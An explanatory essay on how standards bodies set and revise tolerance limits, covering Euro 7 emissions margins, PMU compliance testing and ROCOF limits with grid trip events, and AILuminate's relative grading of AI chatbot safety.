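The next package of limits, Euro 7, applies to new types of car from the last quarter of 2026 and to all new cars a year later. AVL (2025), which sells emissions-testing equipment, calls the final law "softened" and lists the same car limits as Euro 6, so the diesel limit for NOx is still 80 milligrams.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) also requires cars to stay within emissions limits for longer, to reflect their average life, and to carry sensors that continuously monitor their emissions. It calls for road tests in normal driving with as few restrictions as possible.

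The Commission had wanted to go further, and a recital in its proposal, preserved by Parltrack (2023), stated that road testing "no longer requires the use of conformity factors". A member of the European Parliament proposed deleting it, and the recitals of the adopted law do not include it. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, refer to a United Nations regulation for the road test. DieselNet reports that this regulation has the same 10 percent margin as the final stages of Euro 6, so the margin probably still applies in Euro 7.

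### The marks of a defensible allowance

The diesel case suggests that a standards body should state the reason for each part of an allowance, so that readers can distinguish a reasonable margin from a concession to manufacturers. The Commission gave two reasons, measurement error and extra time for carmakers, but combined them in a single factor of 2.1. This made it look as though instruments could be wrong by more than the entire limit. Two separate figures would have let critics accept the margin for error and still oppose the extra time.

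An allowance for measurement error should be based on a measurement of that error. The 50 percent margin was higher than the 30 percent the JRC had reported, though for a stated technical reason. The current 10 percent is lower than the 23 percent in the JRC's 2021 report. Dornoff writes that the Commission based the reduction on a JRC study, but with a margin below 23 percent, manufacturers now carry some of the risk of a faulty reading. They can reduce that risk by designing cars that emit well under 80 milligrams. An allowance for adaptation is harder to size because it depends on what manufacturers could achieve with real effort, which only they know.

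An end date matters most for that second kind of allowance. The transitional factor ended for new types in January 2020, as planned, which is the best evidence that it was not a permanent concession. Measurement error does not disappear on a fixed date, so the Council was right to ask for evidence before ending the margin. But the promised annual reviews did not lower the margin every year. JRC reports supported a margin of 32 percent in 2020 and 23 percent in 2021, while the legal margin remained at 43 percent for new types until September 2023. A rule that automatically lowers the margin to the latest estimate would have avoided this delay.

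Publishing the results against the original limit lets outsiders check whether the allowance is still needed. European carmakers must publish their road-test data, and a new car's certificate states its maximum NOx emissions on the road, so a buyer can see whether a car that passed at 168 milligrams would also have passed at 80. Since 2023, independent testers have been able to get the full reports free within ten days, and any violation they find triggers the same corrective procedure as one found in an official test. However, Dornoff criticises the EU for cutting the vehicle data that manufacturers must disclose for such tests and for keeping its central database closed to the public.

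## Did the devices improve, or did the test become easier?

More products may pass after a revision because manufacturers have improved them or because the revision made the test easier. The pass rate alone doesn't show which happened. None of the twelve PMUs that NIST first tested met the 2011 limits. By March 2014, three of nine devices met the amended limits, but both the devices and the standard had changed.

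### Two-way scoring

Two-way scoring tests old and new products against both the old and the new version of a standard. Suppose a laboratory does this with ten models and their ten successors:

| | Old limits | New limits |
|---|---|---|
| Old devices | 0 pass | 3 pass |
| New devices | 2 pass | 8 pass |

The usual before-and-after figures would show passes rising from zero to eight, which combines the effects of the new limits and the redesign. Each row of the table covers the same devices, so comparing across it shows that the new limits let three more of the old devices pass and six more of the new ones. Comparing down a column, where the limits are the same, shows that redesign added two passes under the old limits and five under the new.

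The effects of the new limits and the redesigned devices have no fixed sizes because they depend on each other. Suppose that, of the eight models that passed, three needed only the new limits and two others needed only the redesign. The remaining three passed only because both had changed, so it makes no sense to credit them to either cause. If the analyst changes the limits first, the limits account for three passes and the devices for five, but if the devices change first, they account for two and the limits for six.

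The new version of a standard may also include a new test method. If only a limit has changed, the laboratory can rescore its stored readings with almost no extra work. If the input signal has changed, as when IEEE replaced the combined modulation test with an amplitude-only one, the laboratory must still have an old device to run the new test on.

The test equipment has to stay the same too, or the laboratory must correct for any differences. Ghiga, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Steady-State PMU Compliance Test under C37.118.1a-2014*, found that their signal generator lagged by 142 microseconds. At 50 hertz this shifts the angle by about 2.6 degrees, which alone produces a TVE of about 4.5 percent, against a limit of 1 percent. They corrected for the lag. If they had run one round of tests before the correction and another after it, every device would have seemed to improve.

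### Three passes out of nine

NIST's published results fill only part of the table:

| | 2011 limits | 2014 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Devices as first submitted | None of 12 passed | No count published |
| Revised devices | No count published | 3 of 9 passed by March 2014, and 2 were close |

There is some indirect evidence about the devices as first submitted. In October 2013, while NIST was re-testing every device against the draft amendment, Goldstein reported that some results had improved because of the relaxed requirements. But most manufacturers still had to revise their devices to pass. According to his March 2014 slides, three devices passed after manufacturers supplied new firmware or hardware, so the easier limits were apparently not enough on their own.

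Some of the improvement clearly came from the devices. Four manufacturers had devices that reported the frequency late. Three of them fixed the fault with firmware, which improved the readings under any version of the standard.

It is harder to tell whether better devices or easier limits explain the out-of-band results. All twelve devices failed this test at first, and three manufacturers then supplied updates that passed. The amendment removed the ROCOF limit from this test but kept the frequency limit. The device in Goldstein's example had exceeded both, so its maker still had to improve the filter. However, the amendment also eased limits in other tests, which gave M class devices the extra time that a stronger filter needs and may have made the better filters possible.

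If so, the missing count of revised M-class devices that met the 2011 limits may well have been zero. A device with a longer filter would reject stray signals better than its predecessor but could fail the old time limits without being worse overall. Two-way scoring should therefore compare devices limit by limit as well as by their overall verdict.

Some of the 2011 failures also came from faults in the standard. *Testing and Enhancement of the Dynamic Performance of a Phasor Measurement Unit* (Gurusinghe, Rajapakse and Narendra, 2014) tests the published reference filters in an actual PMU and reports inadequacies in the M class filter and several minor inconsistencies in the error limits. A device that failed because of such faults could pass the corrected standard without having improved, and its earlier failure was not good evidence that it was poor.

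### Every device on sale still failed

A pass rate can rise even if no device improves, because a different set of products is being counted. The nine devices counted in March 2014 were not simply later versions of the original twelve. Fifteen manufacturers were taking part by then, and NIST had fully assessed nine devices, was testing three more and had not started on another three.

Goldstein's final report covers ten devices, six on sale and four prototypes. It gives the latest re-test results and states that all the limits are the same as in 2014.

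| Device | Status | Result | Main failures or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On sale | Fails | ROCOF in several tests; frequency in the out-of-band test at the three fastest rates |
| B | On sale | Fails | Frequency on the ramp; out-of-band test; overshoot after a step |
| C | On sale | Fails | Frequency on steady signals and the ramp; out-of-band test |
| E | On sale, M class only | Fails | Frequency on the ramp; out-of-band test; phase modulation |
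| G | On sale, M class only | Fails | Phasor, frequency and ROCOF on the ramp; out-of-band test |
| I | On sale, M class only | Fails | Phasor and frequency on the ramp; frequency in the out-of-band test |
| F | Prototype | Fails | ROCOF on steady signals and, in M class, on the ramp |
| D | Prototype | Undecided | P class settling time too close to the limit to call |
| J | Prototype | No failures | No out-of-band result at two of the six M class rates |
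| H | Prototype | Passes | None |

Only PMU H has a complete set of passes. Including J makes two out of ten, and including the undecided D makes three. All three were prototypes. Since none of the commercial devices in the final report passed, the three passes announced in March 2014 probably came from prototypes too.

The sample included six products that a utility could buy, and all six still failed under the amended standard. All six missed the frequency limit in the out-of-band test at three or more reporting rates. Five also missed the frequency limit in the ramp test at every rate for which NIST reported a result.

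Ghiga and colleagues got similar results in a different laboratory. They tested three commercial PMUs from different vendors at 50 reports a second. In the out-of-band test, all three exceeded the frequency limit and one also exceeded the phasor limit.

The same experiment provides a little of the missing evidence, because it also compared the readings with the ROCOF limits that IEEE had suspended. In the harmonic test, all three devices stayed well within the old limit, so removing it did not help them. In the out-of-band test, they exceeded the old limit of 0.1 hertz per second, but removing it still did not let them pass, because they also failed on frequency.

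The devices in these later tests may not have been newer designs. Ghiga and colleagues do not say whether the manufacturers had revised the devices in response to the amendment. They also tested only steady signals, so their results do not show how the devices would have performed against the old limits for ramps and steps.

### Comparing the same device in two tables

NIST's October 2013 slides include results for seven devices in the frequency-range test. The final report shows results for the same test under the 2014 limits. NIST seems to have used the same letter for each device in both, since PMU G has identical results in the two tables and PMU E has no result at 12 reports a second in either.

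For this test, the amendment raised the ROCOF limit from 0.01 to 0.1 hertz per second but left the phasor limit at 1 percent. Comparing the two tables therefore gives some idea of why a verdict changed.

- PMU E failed on ROCOF at all five listed rates in October 2013 and passed at the same five in the final report. Goldstein explains that the data for 12 reports a second were corrupted and could not be recovered. A new run would have replaced them, so NIST probably scored the old readings again. If so, the relaxed limit explains the whole change.
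- PMU D, one of the prototypes, failed on the phasor in five of the nine configurations listed. In the final report it passed in all of them, although the phasor limit had not changed. Either its maker had improved it or NIST had corrected its own equipment.
- PMU B failed on ROCOF in all eight configurations listed and later passed in all of them. The 2013 slides include plots of its errors. At 10, 15 and 20 reports a second, the scales end at 0.06 hertz per second. If the plots show all the readings, the device already met the new limit at those rates without any change to its firmware.

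PMU C failed on both frequency and ROCOF in the two tables, so neither revision had solved its problems in M class.

This comparison covers one of the easier tests, and some of the final tables are puzzling. PMU G, which is sold to utilities, is a real null device because it always reports a ROCOF of zero. The amendment was meant to make such a device fail, but PMU G passed the ROCOF part of the phase modulation test at 30 reports a second. Its table also lists a ROCOF pass in the out-of-band test, where the amendment had removed the limit, and includes the combined modulation test, which IEEE had replaced. NIST therefore seems to have scored at least part of PMU G's results against the old standard.

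PMU B's result is also puzzling. In March 2014, Goldstein used PMU B as his example of the 34-millisecond delay and reported that new firmware had fixed the problem. Yet the final report still shows it missing the frequency limit on the ramp. The table may omit the successful re-test, or the new firmware may have fixed the delay without bringing the error within the limit. The table gives no dates or firmware versions for its verdicts, so it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

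### Certification came later

The first certificate under the IEEE conformity programme shows that a commercial device could eventually pass the amended standard. Thomasnet's *SEL Axion® Becomes First IEEE-certified PMU* reports that Consumers Energy Laboratory Services, an independent IEEE-authorised laboratory, tested the Axion for compliance. The certificate is dated 1 December 2015, twenty months after IEEE approved the amendment.

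IEEE's *ICAP Phasor Measurement Unit (PMU) Conformity Assessment Program* lists nine certified products from nine companies, the latest from June 2023. IEEE certified the first three under version 2 of its test specification and the other six under version 3, which it published in July 2019 to test devices against the joint IEC/IEEE standard of 2018. Because the later certificates are based on a different version of the standard, the combined count cannot show whether devices improved between 2015 and 2023.

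The registry also lists only the devices that passed, not how many companies submitted for testing, so it cannot be used to calculate a pass rate. It does not publish the errors behind each certificate, which would show whether a device passed narrowly or would also have met the 2011 limits. It does record the firmware version that IEEE certified, so a later tester could identify the device exactly.

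The nine certificates issued in almost eight years may undercount the products that could pass, because certification is voluntary and costs money. According to IEEE (2022), testing typically took two to three weeks, and the complete programme for both classes and both grid frequencies cost $25,200 for testing plus $18,000 for certification. A company could pay less by certifying a single class. In March 2014, Goldstein reported concerns that laboratories might find the market too small to justify the initial investment. By January 2026, IEEE had put the programme on hold until it could find a new authorised laboratory.

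Martin (2026) writes in *Synchrophasor Measurement Standard* that the standard with dynamic definitions has been in service for 15 years without significant concerns from manufacturers or users. This is weak evidence that the devices improved, because an easy test would also draw few complaints, and a utility may not notice a wrong reading unless it has another instrument to compare it with.

### Keep the old units and publish the errors

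A standards body can collect the missing evidence cheaply if it plans to do so before revising a standard. The laboratory should keep at least one unit of each old product, with its original firmware and settings, so that it can test the old and revised products on the same equipment. This is easier in one respect for PMUs, because much of the improvement came from firmware and a laboratory can keep a copy of the old version. In other cases the laboratory may have to buy the units, since a manufacturer will want its prototype back.

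The laboratory should also publish the measured errors with each verdict, so that anyone can score them again when a limit changes, or discover that the laboratory used the wrong limit.

In *Experiences with Dynamic PMU Compliance Testing using Standard Relay Testing Equipment*, Kilter, Palu and colleagues tested PMUs from three vendors, also labelled A, B and C, and concluded that the devices failed most of the dynamic tests. On a rising frequency ramp, the largest ROCOF errors were 0.095 hertz per second for their PMU B and 0.05 for their PMU C. They counted both as failures against a limit of 0.01, but that was the 2011 limit for steady signals. The ramp limit was 0.1. Both results pass under that limit, as do the errors of 0.075 and 0.015 on the falling ramp.

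They also reported a frequency error of 0.0009 hertz for PMU A on the falling ramp and counted it as a failure, although the limit they used was 0.005 hertz. Unless the printed figure is wrong, the device passed.

All three devices still failed the voltage-step test, registering the change 28 to 56 milliseconds away from the correct time, against a limit of 5. Publishing the measured errors lets readers distinguish large failures from narrow ones and from scoring mistakes. Applying the right limit changed the ROCOF verdicts without any change to the devices or the standard. If Kilter and colleagues had published only "pass" or "fail", a later laboratory using the right limit could have mistaken its results for an improvement in the devices.

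### Test something the standard leaves out

Even with more complete records, two-way scoring could show improvement in a device that measures a real grid no better than before. NIST gave manufacturers their detailed results and let them submit revised devices for the same tests. This helped them find faults, but it also allowed them to adjust a device to suit only the test signals. Such a device would score better under both the old and the new limits.

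A laboratory can check for this by testing devices under conditions that neither version of the standard includes, as NIST did when it cooked foods other than hamburgers under new smoke alarms. Kilter and colleagues added a test in which the voltage rose by 10 percent in one of the grid's three phases and fell by 10 percent in another, while the frequency dropped to 49 hertz. PMU A, which had settled fastest and overshot least in the standard step tests, reported an incorrect voltage for almost 1.5 seconds.

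Blair and Roscoe (2017), in *Adaptive-Filter PMU Hardware Validation to IEEE C37.118.1a Requirements*, tested their own prototype with several disturbances at once and with a simulated grid fault. In steady-signal tests, the prototype's TVE was as low as 0.01 percent, a hundredth of the standard's limit. They still argued for testing all PMUs under realistic worst-case conditions, because a large margin in a simple test does not guarantee accurate readings when several disturbances happen at once.

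These extra tests do not need limits, which helps when nobody yet knows what limit would be reasonable. The laboratory can apply the same signal to the old and new devices and compare their errors. It should choose the signals independently of the manufacturers and disclose them only after the designs are final, or the companies may tune their devices to those signals too. The same precaution applies to AI benchmarks, where developers can train a model on published questions.

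## Were the removed limits needed?

Whether IEEE was right to drop the ROCOF limits from the M class harmonic and out-of-band tests depends on whether any application needed accurate ROCOF readings on a grid with harmonics and stray signals. Even complete test records would not show that. The working group knew of no such application in 2014, but engineers soon had reason to look for one, because generators were disconnecting from grids when the frequency was normal.

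### Who uses ROCOF

Many wind farms, solar parks and small power stations feed a local distribution network. If a fault separates that network from the main grid, these generators can keep part of it live and endanger repair crews, so their owners install loss-of-mains relays. Generation and demand in the separated part rarely match, so its frequency drifts, and the relay disconnects ("trips") the generator when the rate of change of frequency (ROCOF) exceeds a threshold.

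ROCOF could also help with load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off some customers when a grid has lost more generation than its reserves can replace. Traditional schemes act only once the frequency has fallen to a fixed level. A scheme based on ROCOF could act sooner, because the frequency falls fastest just after a large loss. PAC World's *CIGRE B5 Industry Updates* mentions only a handful of attempts at this and strong reservations among system operators.

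A newer use is fast frequency response, in which batteries or wind turbines inject power as soon as the frequency starts to fall. Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Redefinition of Frequency and ROCOF*, describe a British project that requires the full response within half a second of the event. Measuring the change, sending the signal and raising the power all have to happen within that half-second.

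The PMU standard doesn't govern relays or these controllers. But in 2017, according to Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues, no standard specified how a relay should calculate ROCOF, so the PMU standard had become the only common reference for devices that measure ROCOF over short windows. A gap in that standard could therefore also matter to people who use relays or these controllers.

### Why a phase step looks like a frequency change

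A short circuit or a switching operation can abruptly shift the angle of the voltage wave while the generators keep turning at the same speed. A measuring device calculates frequency from how far the angle advances during its window, so the jump shows up as a brief change in frequency. Averaged over the window, the false change in hertz is

phase step in degrees ÷ (360 × window length in seconds)

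A 10-degree phase step in a 100-millisecond window gives a false frequency change of about 0.28 hertz. ROCOF is affected more because the false change appears and disappears within a fraction of a second.

In January 2017, a storm over south-east England caused several faults on 400-kilovolt lines within minutes. Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues report that the faults lasted less than 150 milliseconds each and produced phase steps of up to 20 degrees. The underlying frequency did not change, but three P class PMUs, with windows of 40 to 60 milliseconds, reported frequencies up to 1 hertz too low and 0.7 hertz too high. A 20-degree step in a 60-millisecond window accounts for 0.9 hertz of error by the formula.

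A longer window reduces the error but spreads it over more time. If a relay compares two frequency readings half a second apart and one of them is 1 hertz too low, it calculates a ROCOF of 2 hertz per second. On a large grid, the true value is normally below 0.2 hertz per second.

The limits that IEEE removed would not have prevented any of this. The step test allows any ROCOF reading until the permitted response time is over, so a device can comply while reporting meaningless values during the step, whether or not the standard also sets limits for harmonics or stray signals.

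Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues propose changing what the device tries to measure. They split the angle of the wave into two parts:

x(t) = Xm cos[θ(t) + ψ(t)]

Here ψ contains the sudden steps and θ contains the slower movement, and the device calculates frequency and ROCOF from θ alone. To do this, the device would have to recognise a step within a cycle or two and remove its effect from a longer window. The European project described below developed such a method, but by May 2019 nobody had run it in real time on a grid.

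### Generators that tripped without need

In May 2016, a line fault in south-west England, probably caused by lightning, shifted the voltage phase angle by 5 or 6 degrees at the nearest phasor measurement unit (PMU). About 400 megawatts of solar generation tripped. Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues attribute this to vector-shift relays, a type of loss-of-mains relay that responds to a jump in angle, usually of 6 to 12 degrees. The relays worked as designed, but a jump of that size can also occur while the main grid is still connected.

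Three months later, a wildfire in southern California affected several high-voltage lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of generation. Some solar plants disconnected because a phase jump had pushed their calculated frequency past the trip level.

Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues do not attribute the trips in either case to a PMU or its standard. In *Standard Tests and Requirements for Rate-of-Change of Frequency (ROCOF) Measurements*, Wright and Rietveld (2019) list the 2014 relaxation of the PMU limits just before the growing problem of false trips but give no evidence that one caused the other.

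Britain dealt with false trips by making its relays less sensitive. The recommended threshold rose from as low as 0.125 hertz per second to 1 hertz per second, measured over half a second. Since February 2018, newly connected generators have not been allowed to use vector-shift protection. However, a less sensitive relay may fail to detect a real separation from the main grid. Wright and Rietveld estimate that this risk rose about a hundredfold, though their slides do not explain how they arrived at the figure.

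Unreliable ROCOF measurements, the reason given for the change, are only part of the explanation. As wind and solar power replace heavy spinning turbines, a grid loses inertia and its frequency changes faster, so a relay set to 0.125 hertz per second would trip more often even with a perfect measurement.

### The power cut of 9 August 2019

Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) describes how lightning struck a transmission line north of London and about 150 megawatts of small generators tripped on vector shift. The Hornsea wind farm and a steam turbine at the Little Barford power station also failed. Within about a second, the grid had lost more than 1,130 megawatts.

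The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 hertz per second. Some generators still had relays with the old setting, and Ofgem estimates that a further 350 to 430 megawatts tripped "unnecessarily" as a result. After another turbine failed, the frequency dropped below 48.8 hertz and automatic load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers.

These trips were unnecessary, but the relays had correctly measured how fast the frequency was falling. They tripped because their threshold was too low for the grid of 2019. Before they acted, losses had already exceeded the 1,000 megawatts that the system operator had secured against, so the old settings made the event worse but were not its only cause.

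The estimates are rough. The system operator's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (ESO, 2019) cites simulations that suggested a loss of about 150 megawatts from vector shift, and attributes the rest of the missing small generation to ROCOF relays. The distribution companies reported losing 462 megawatts, but without confirmation from the generators they could not tell which type of relay had disconnected each one.

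*An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) reports that old relays still limited how fast the operator could let the frequency change, while a national programme was already changing their settings to 1 hertz per second, or 0.5 for thermal power stations. Restoring the PMU limits would not have changed any of these settings.

### Setting limits from what users need

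The false trips showed that ROCOF mattered, but not how accurately a device had to measure it. From June 2016 to May 2019, several national measurement institutes, including the British and Dutch ones, studied this question with the University of Strathclyde in a project partly funded by the European Union.

Unlike IEEE, the researchers began by consulting users. Wright and Rietveld report that the project asked users what they did with ROCOF, how accurate it had to be, how long they could wait for a reading, and what error would make it useless. The researchers combined the answers with *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, to define three use cases, each with its own accuracy and latency requirements.

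They then designed test signals based partly on conditions they had measured on real grids (Rietveld, Wright and Roscoe, 2019, *Requirements and test conditions for reliable rate-of-change-of-frequency measurements*). Their tests add twelve harmonics at once, while the PMU standard adds one at a time. They also include a test with random noise, which the PMU standard lacks, and a phase step of 17 degrees. The existing step is 6 degrees, according to the project's comparison.

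The table gives some of the largest ROCOF errors the project would allow, in hertz per second. Use case 1 is for the quickest measurements and use case 3 for the slowest.

| Test signal | Use case 1 | Use case 2 | Use case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve harmonics at once | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Stray signal at 10% strength, more than 40 Hz above the grid frequency | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Stray signal at 5% strength, closer to the grid frequency | No target | 0.6 | 0.3 |
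| Random noise at 3% strength | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Voltage dip of 40% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Phase step of 17 degrees | 50 | 25 | 5 |

The two limits that IEEE removed look equally arbitrary compared with these targets. The out-of-band limit was 0.1 hertz per second for every M class device. For a strong stray signal well above the grid frequency, that was 25 times stricter than the target for the quickest use and ten times looser than the target for the slowest. Although the test signals differ, the harmonic limit of 6 hertz per second was hundreds of times looser than any of the three targets, so a PMU could have met it and still been useless to all these users.

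IEEE's smallest limits came closer to what users wanted. Wright and Rietveld conclude that typical applications need errors below 0.1 hertz per second, preferably below 0.05 and ideally no more than 0.01. IEEE set the limit at the ideal, 0.01, in 2011 and raised it to the upper bound, 0.1, in 2014. The working group had evidently chosen a sensible range without asking users.

The difference matters on a large grid. In one outage that ENTSO-E recorded in continental Europe, the frequency fell at only 0.010 to 0.015 hertz per second, so an error of 0.1 hertz per second would hide it.

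These targets have weaknesses too. The project described the users' answers as a "wish list", and people who do not pay for accuracy may ask for more than they need. The phase-step targets, however, are very loose. Even in the slowest use case, they allow an error of 5 hertz per second, five times the new British relay threshold. A relay could therefore trip falsely on a measurement that met every target, unless it waited for the reading to settle or ignored the step.

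### Could a device meet the targets?

The project adapted the simple design in IEEE's reference model by giving it different filters. It tried three on a 50 hertz signal:

- With a latency of 50 milliseconds, the filter left an error of 2.4 hertz per second when the stray signal was at 10 percent strength. Wright and Rietveld considered it usable only where engineers understood or controlled the noise and distortion on the grid. They intended it for load shedding and fast frequency response.
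- With a latency of 130 milliseconds, the error fell to about 0.11.
- With a latency of 250 milliseconds, it was below 0.01, and the filter kept the error from noise to 0.03 even inside an ironworks. This suited loss-of-mains relays. But it could follow real swings only up to 1.88 a second, slightly short of the project's goal of 2.

Each result meets the target for its use case. None of the filters would suit all three, because the quickest lets too much through and the slowest takes up half the time available for a fast response. A single ROCOF limit for all M class devices would have been unsuitable for one group of users or the other.

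Rietveld, Wright and Roscoe (2020), in *Reliable Rate-of-Change-of-Frequency Measurements*, ran several published algorithms on the proposed signals and concluded that engineers can design algorithms to meet all the targets. This weakens the argument that ROCOF limits could not have been both demanding and achievable. It is less informative about what manufacturers could have sold in 2014, since an algorithm is only one part of a device, and the targets allowed slow measurements more time than the 2011 standard did.

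### Whether PMUs are good enough for load shedding

Frigo, Derviškadić and colleagues (2019) criticise the amendment more directly in *PMU-Based ROCOF Measurements*. IEEE had also relaxed the P class harmonic limit, to 0.4 hertz per second. Frigo and colleagues argue that errors of that size make ROCOF "totally unreliable" for load shedding and similar uses.

To find out how well PMUs could perform, they simulated three published algorithms, one with two ways of calculating ROCOF. They used windows of 60 milliseconds, typical of P class, and 100 milliseconds, typical of M class.

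The first signal imitated the Quebec grid, with strong harmonics and stray signals and a true ROCOF that swung between −1.5 and 1.5 hertz per second. With the short window, 95 percent of the errors were below 1.1 hertz per second for the best method and below 10.5 for the worst, and the readings had almost no correlation with the true values. With the longer window, 95 percent of the best method's errors were below 0.38 hertz per second, and its correlation with the true values rose to 96 percent. Good rejection of harmonics and stray signals, which the removed limits were supposed to ensure, therefore determined whether the readings were useful.

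The second signal imitated a slow oscillation across continental Europe in December 2016. All the methods met the standard's limits for a frequency ramp, but those limits were too loose to detect how poorly the methods tracked this signal. Even the best method had a correlation of only 40 percent with the true ROCOF. The signal's published parameters imply that the true ROCOF never exceeded about 0.011 hertz per second, while the best method's errors reached 0.03, so a device that always reported zero would have been more accurate.

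The third was a recording of engineers deliberately separating part of an Italian city's network from the grid. The angle jumped by about 8 degrees, and the short-window methods gave a ROCOF of about 20 hertz per second, although the model fitted to the recording contained no change in frequency.

Frigo and colleagues then simulated load shedding on a grid with ten conventional generators and four wind farms. When three generators failed, removing 1.5 gigawatts, a scheme based on frequency shed too little load and the grid collapsed within two seconds. Two schemes based on ROCOF from PMUs prevented the collapse. The scheme with the more accurate M class PMU left 11.6 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, compared with 13.9 for the one with a P class PMU.

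This is good evidence that ROCOF can be valuable for load shedding, and weaker evidence that PMUs on sale are accurate enough. The researchers had designed the ROCOF scheme for this low-inertia grid, while the frequency scheme followed general European guidelines. The simulated noise was also mild, at 80 decibels below the signal. Wright and Rietveld put the noise from an instrument's own input circuits at 74 decibels below the signal, and they measured noise only 35 decibels below it on a public network near an ironworks. But the less accurate PMU still prevented the blackout, so load shedding after a very large loss may not need the precision that IEEE first required.

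### What replaced the removed limits

Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues had expected the joint IEC/IEEE standard of 2018 to be a slight update of the existing one, and it evidently left the ROCOF question open. In May 2019, Wright and Rietveld were still asking whether to adjust its limits to match users' needs, and were proposing tests for noise, larger phase steps, and a step combined with a ramp. According to EURAMET's *EMPIR webinar on smart grids is generating discussion amongst experts*, the head of the PMU standards group supported the event where they presented the results.

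Meanwhile, the IEC addressed other uses of ROCOF in separate documents. *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2019) sets requirements and tests for relays that act on frequency or ROCOF. These relays had no common standard when the solar plants tripped in 2016. An IEC technical specification (2023) covers measurements that control local generators and loads. It includes tests for rejecting harmonics and stray signals, a test of how quickly ROCOF settles, and an annex of use cases.

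The European project probably contributed to the second document, the specification. According to EURAMET's *Standard tests and requirements for rate-of-change of frequency (ROCOF) measurements*, the project supplied material for three of the five new chapters in a draft IEC standard for renewable generators and storage, which fits the specification's scope. But that scope, as listed on GlobalSpec, leaves time-stamped measurements to the PMU standard, so a utility that wants ROCOF from a PMU can't rely on the specification.

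Riepnieks and Kirkham (2016), in *Rate of Change of Frequency Measurement*, argued for abandoning attempts to measure real-world ROCOF in a short PMU window until researchers better understood power-system noise. On that view, IEEE was right to remove limits that encouraged people to trust ROCOF readings. The project's later results suggest they were too pessimistic about windows of a quarter of a second or more, but largely right about the shortest ones. Cazal, Frigo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate PMU Frequency and ROCOF Tracking via IpQPFT*, still consider the usual method, subtracting successive frequency readings, inadequate when grid conditions change quickly.

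IEEE had good reason to remove the old limits, since they matched none of the three use cases, and the official reports and field studies do not trace any false trip to their removal. It had much less reason to leave nothing in their place. Frigo and colleagues' Quebec simulation shows that a PMU's ROCOF reading can be worthless on a distorted grid, and after 2014 an M class device with this problem could pass every test without its buyer learning of it. Even without a limit, IEEE could have required manufacturers to publish the ROCOF error in both tests. Users would then have known which devices to avoid, and the working group would have had several years of measurements by the time the European project worked out what users needed.

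## AI safety benchmarks that every model fails

The working group behind the 2011 ROCOF limits set them by simulation because it didn't know what accuracy users needed. People who design safety tests for AI models also have little to base a limit on when they decide how many harmful answers a model may give before it counts as unsafe.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software. A capability benchmark that every model fails is hard, so it can measure progress for longer. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents, models that act through software tools, on customer-service tasks. Even the best agents completed fewer than half, and Yao and colleagues took this as a reason to develop better methods.

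Safety benchmarks measure whether a model does something it shouldn't, such as helping a user plan a crime. If every model fails such a benchmark, the result is the same as for PMUs and smoke alarms, where no device tested met the requirement.

Most AI benchmarks produce a percentage but have no pass mark, so readers must decide whether a score is good enough. If a single forbidden answer counts as failure, whether a model passes depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. A model that gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without one, and a 0.005 percent chance of getting through 10,000.

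The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots and comes closer to setting a pass mark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the grade "Good" as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot. MLCommons (2026) has also announced an AILuminate assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, so companies may come to treat a grade as a certificate.

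### Grades that depend on other models

*AILuminate* (2025), the benchmark's technical paper, describes an official test of 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of AI models judges whether each of the tested model's answers violates MLCommons' guidelines. The percentage of violating answers determines the model's grade.

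| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by finding the two safest publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using the worse of their two scores.

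MLCommons wanted the grades to reflect what safe, widely available systems can achieve with current technology. Under this rule, at least two small models always earn Good or better, so a pass mark of Good can never fail every model, as the 2011 PMU standard did. MLCommons made the top grade, Excellent, absolute to encourage developers to go beyond what any current system achieves. That makes it a technology-forcing limit, though it has no deadline or penalty.

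MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English-language grades for 15 systems. None earned Excellent, four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The Poor grade went to OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control because its developers did less to make it safe. If OLMo had done well, the test would probably have been too easy. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the grades are an unreliable guide to the chatbots people use in late 2026.

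A relative grade can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model always gives violating answers to 6 percent of the prompts:

| Reference rate | Model's rate divided by reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 6% | 1.0 | Good |
| 3% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 1.5% | 4.0 | Poor |

The unchanged model's grade falls from Very Good to Poor as small open models become safer. It can also rise from Fair to Good if a developer withdraws one of the two best small models and the reference rate goes from 3 percent back to 6. Such withdrawals do happen; the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems whose providers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

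The English grades show how easily the reference rate could have fallen. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, earned Very Good, so its rate was at most half the reference rate. If one other small model had matched it, the reference rate would have fallen by at least half. Every system with a rate between 0.75 and 1.5 times the old reference would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor, including the model whose rate had been the reference.

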